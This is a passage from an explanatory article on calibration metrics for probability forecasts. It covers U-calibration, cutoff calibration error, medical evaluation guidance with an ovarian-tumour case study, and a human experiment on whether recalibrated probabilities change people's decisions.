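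Kleinberg and colleagues prove that for any single bounded proper score, forecasts can score as well as the base rate even when some user would do substantially better by following the base rate. They propose U-calibration error, the most that any user with bounded payoffs could have gained by following the base rate instead of the forecasts. The largest gain among decisions with a single threshold is at least half of this maximum.

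U-calibration is a weaker requirement than calibration. Hu and Wu describe a forecaster who predicts 0.25 whenever the event will not happen and 0.75 whenever it will. Nobody would do better with the base rate of 0.5, so the U-calibration error is zero, although the ECE is 0.25. Someone who should act only above a probability of 0.9 would still miss every event. U-calibration compares the forecasts only with the base rate, whereas CDL measures how much users would gain from recalibration.

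### Measures that are both useful and possible to check

A guarantee based on true ECE is of little use if nobody can show that the true ECE is small. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) calls a metric actionable if a small value guarantees good decisions, and testable if a finite sample can reliably show that the value is small.

For a choice between two actions, with a cost of $t$ for acting needlessly and $1-t$ for failing to act, the extra expected loss from trusting miscalibrated probabilities is provably at most ECE. The factor of 2 in the more general bound disappears here because the two costs add up to 1.

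But ECE isn't testable for models with continuous outputs. Rossellini and colleagues show that if a procedure fits a model to $n$ cases and guarantees a low ECE for any population, the model must usually give most cases one of at most $n^2$ probabilities. Temperature scaling has continuous outputs, so it can't provide such a guarantee. However, the theorem only restricts procedures with strict guarantees. For a guarantee that ECE is below 0.05 with 95% confidence, its formula gives no restriction.

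Distance from calibration has the opposite problem. In the paper's example, 75% of cases are positive, and a model predicts a probability slightly below 0.75 for the positive cases and slightly above 0.75 for the negative ones. Its distance from calibration is close to zero, but a user who acts when the prediction is above 0.75 gets every decision wrong.

They propose a compromise, cutoff calibration error:

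$$\max_I \Big|E\big[(A - C)\,\mathbf{1}(C \in I)\big]\Big|,$$

where $I$ can be any interval of forecasts and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 for forecasts inside it and 0 for the rest. In the guessing example with forecasts of 0.48 and 0.52, an interval that contains only 0.48 gives 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.16, so this metric detects the error that the single bin hid. It never exceeds ECE.

A small cutoff error guarantees that no increasing function of the forecasts would lead to much better decisions. The guarantee doesn't cover the gain from swapping the forecasts of 0.48 and 0.52, because a function that swaps them isn't increasing. Rossellini and colleagues defend the restriction to increasing functions by observing that nobody would take an umbrella only when the forecast chance of rain is between 20% and 50%.

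The metric is testable in principle, but its proven margin of error is large, about 0.22 at 95% confidence with 10,000 cases. Reducing it to 0.02 would take about 1.3 million cases. Real estimates are probably much more accurate than this worst-case formula implies. In 100 simulations with a threshold of 0.35, small values of both ECE and cutoff error were associated with small losses, while distance from calibration was a poor guide to loss. These simulations used the known true rates, so they don't show how well estimates would have worked.

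The same paper proves that isotonic regression achieves a low cutoff error with enough data, whereas Platt scaling can remain miscalibrated even with unlimited data. Isotonic regression had the worst average NLL in the tabular benchmark, but the two results are compatible. A user with bounded payoffs loses little from a forecast of 0 when the true rate is 0.5%, while the same forecast can make NLL infinite.

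*Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) starts from CDL, which is actionable but, like ECE, not testable for continuous forecasts. Chatterjee and Barber argue that their rankECE is both actionable and testable. The true RMSCE is still not testable, because rankECE can be much smaller than RMSCE when the gaps change quickly with confidence.

### Medical guidance

Van Calster and colleagues review 32 performance measures for medical models that predict a yes-or-no outcome in *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*, which The Lancet Digital Health published in December 2025. The 2024 preprint requires that a measure be proper and that it either describe statistical performance alone or account correctly for the consequences of wrong decisions.

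The preprint says the Brier score, log loss and ECE meet both requirements, but it classes all three as "not inadvisable, but not essential either".

| Measure | Reasons for | Reasons against |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score and log loss | Strictly proper, and convenient for comparing models on the same data | Combine calibration with discrimination, and have no intuitive interpretation |
| ECE | Summarises a calibration plot in one number | Hides the kind and direction of error, and depends on how the evaluator groups patients |

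The preprint's table marks ECE as strictly proper, which is wrong by its own definition, because always predicting the base rate also gives an ECE of zero.

Instead of these three, Van Calster and colleagues recommend reporting AUROC, a smoothed calibration plot, net benefit across a range of reasonable thresholds, and a plot of the predicted risks for patients with and without the disease. They argue that good discrimination and calibration aren't enough to show that a model should guide treatment, because neither accounts for the consequences of errors. They accept that overall scores are more useful for choosing between models, which was not their main subject.

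Their case study shows that a large change in ECE can matter little. They tested ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. Clinicians often recommend more extensive surgery at a risk threshold of 10%. The model underestimated the risk overall, so the researchers recalibrated it.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
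| ECE | 0.091 | 0.017 |
| Brier score | 0.133 | 0.118 |
| Log loss per patient | 0.414 | 0.377 |
| AUROC | 0.911 | 0.911 |
| Net benefit at 0.10 | 0.443 | 0.444 |

(The preprint gives log loss as a sum. Its figure after recalibration, 377, must be a misprint for 337, the value it gives for the log-likelihood without the minus sign.)

The published rates show why recalibration hardly changed net benefit. It put about 118 more women above the 10% threshold, and about 13 of them (11%) had a malignant tumour, so extensive surgery was only just worthwhile for this group. The underestimates elsewhere mostly left women on the same side of the threshold.

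This result covers one model at one threshold, and net benefit could change more at others. Clinicians from different countries considered thresholds from 5% to 40% reasonable. The researchers also appear to have fitted the recalibration to the same women they scored, which would make the recalibrated results look better than they should.

Even perfect calibration doesn't guarantee that a model helps patients. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show that models with good calibration after deployment can still harm patients through self-fulfilling prophecies. For example, if a model wrongly predicts that some patients will die even with treatment, doctors may withhold it, and the resulting deaths make the forecasts look accurate. The limits on decision loss assume that acting on a forecast doesn't change the true rate, so they don't cover this harm.

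### Whether calibration changes what people do

The limits also assume that people take probabilities at face value and choose the best action. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, tested how non-experts respond to predicted probabilities. They trained neural networks to predict rain and loan repayment, then recalibrated them with isotonic regression, which improved all three metrics in the table.

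| | ECE | Brier score | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, original | 0.089 | 0.153 | 0.545 |
| Rain, recalibrated | 0.008 | 0.142 | 0.447 |
| Loans, original | 0.064 | 0.142 | 0.442 |
| Loans, recalibrated | 0.006 | 0.137 | 0.424 |

The rain experiment had 150 participants and the loan experiment had 175, all recruited online in the United States. Each person saw 20 cases from one of five versions of the system, with 30 people per version for rain and 35 for loans. They rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity or approve a loan, learned what happened, and rated their trust in the model from 1 to 7.

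One of the five versions showed the original probabilities, and another showed the recalibrated ones. Two others adjusted these probabilities using prospect theory, a psychological account of how people judge risks. With the study's settings, the theory implies that people treat a stated 10% as about 17% and a stated 90% as about 79%. The adjustment reverses this by showing about 10% when the calibrated probability is 17%. The fifth version showed probabilities similar to those in the adjusted, recalibrated version but paired them with random outcomes.

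For each participant, the researchers calculated the correlation between the model's predictions and the person's ratings. Recalibration alone left the correlation almost unchanged: it rose marginally for rain and fell slightly for loans. The version that was both recalibrated and adjusted had the highest correlation in both experiments, and its lead was statistically significant except against the adjusted original model for loans. Trust did not differ significantly between the versions, apart from the one with random outcomes.

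The adjustment deliberately makes the displayed probabilities too extreme, so their ECE should be higher than the ECE of the recalibrated probabilities. Nizri and colleagues also cite 2022 work by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, who found that showing an AI model as more confident than it was could make people's final decisions more accurate. People may therefore not make their best decisions with the probabilities that have the best calibration score.

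The correlation in the 2025 experiment doesn't measure whether people made better decisions. Someone who cancels a picnic whenever the chance of rain is above 30% may be deciding sensibly, but their ratings jump at 30% instead of rising steadily with the forecast, which lowers the correlation. Participants making loan decisions earned bonuses for good ones, so the average bonus for each version would have been a more direct test. The paper gives only the overall average, $0.31. Recalibration improved ECE, the Brier score and NLL together, so the experiment also can't show which of them best predicts how people will act.
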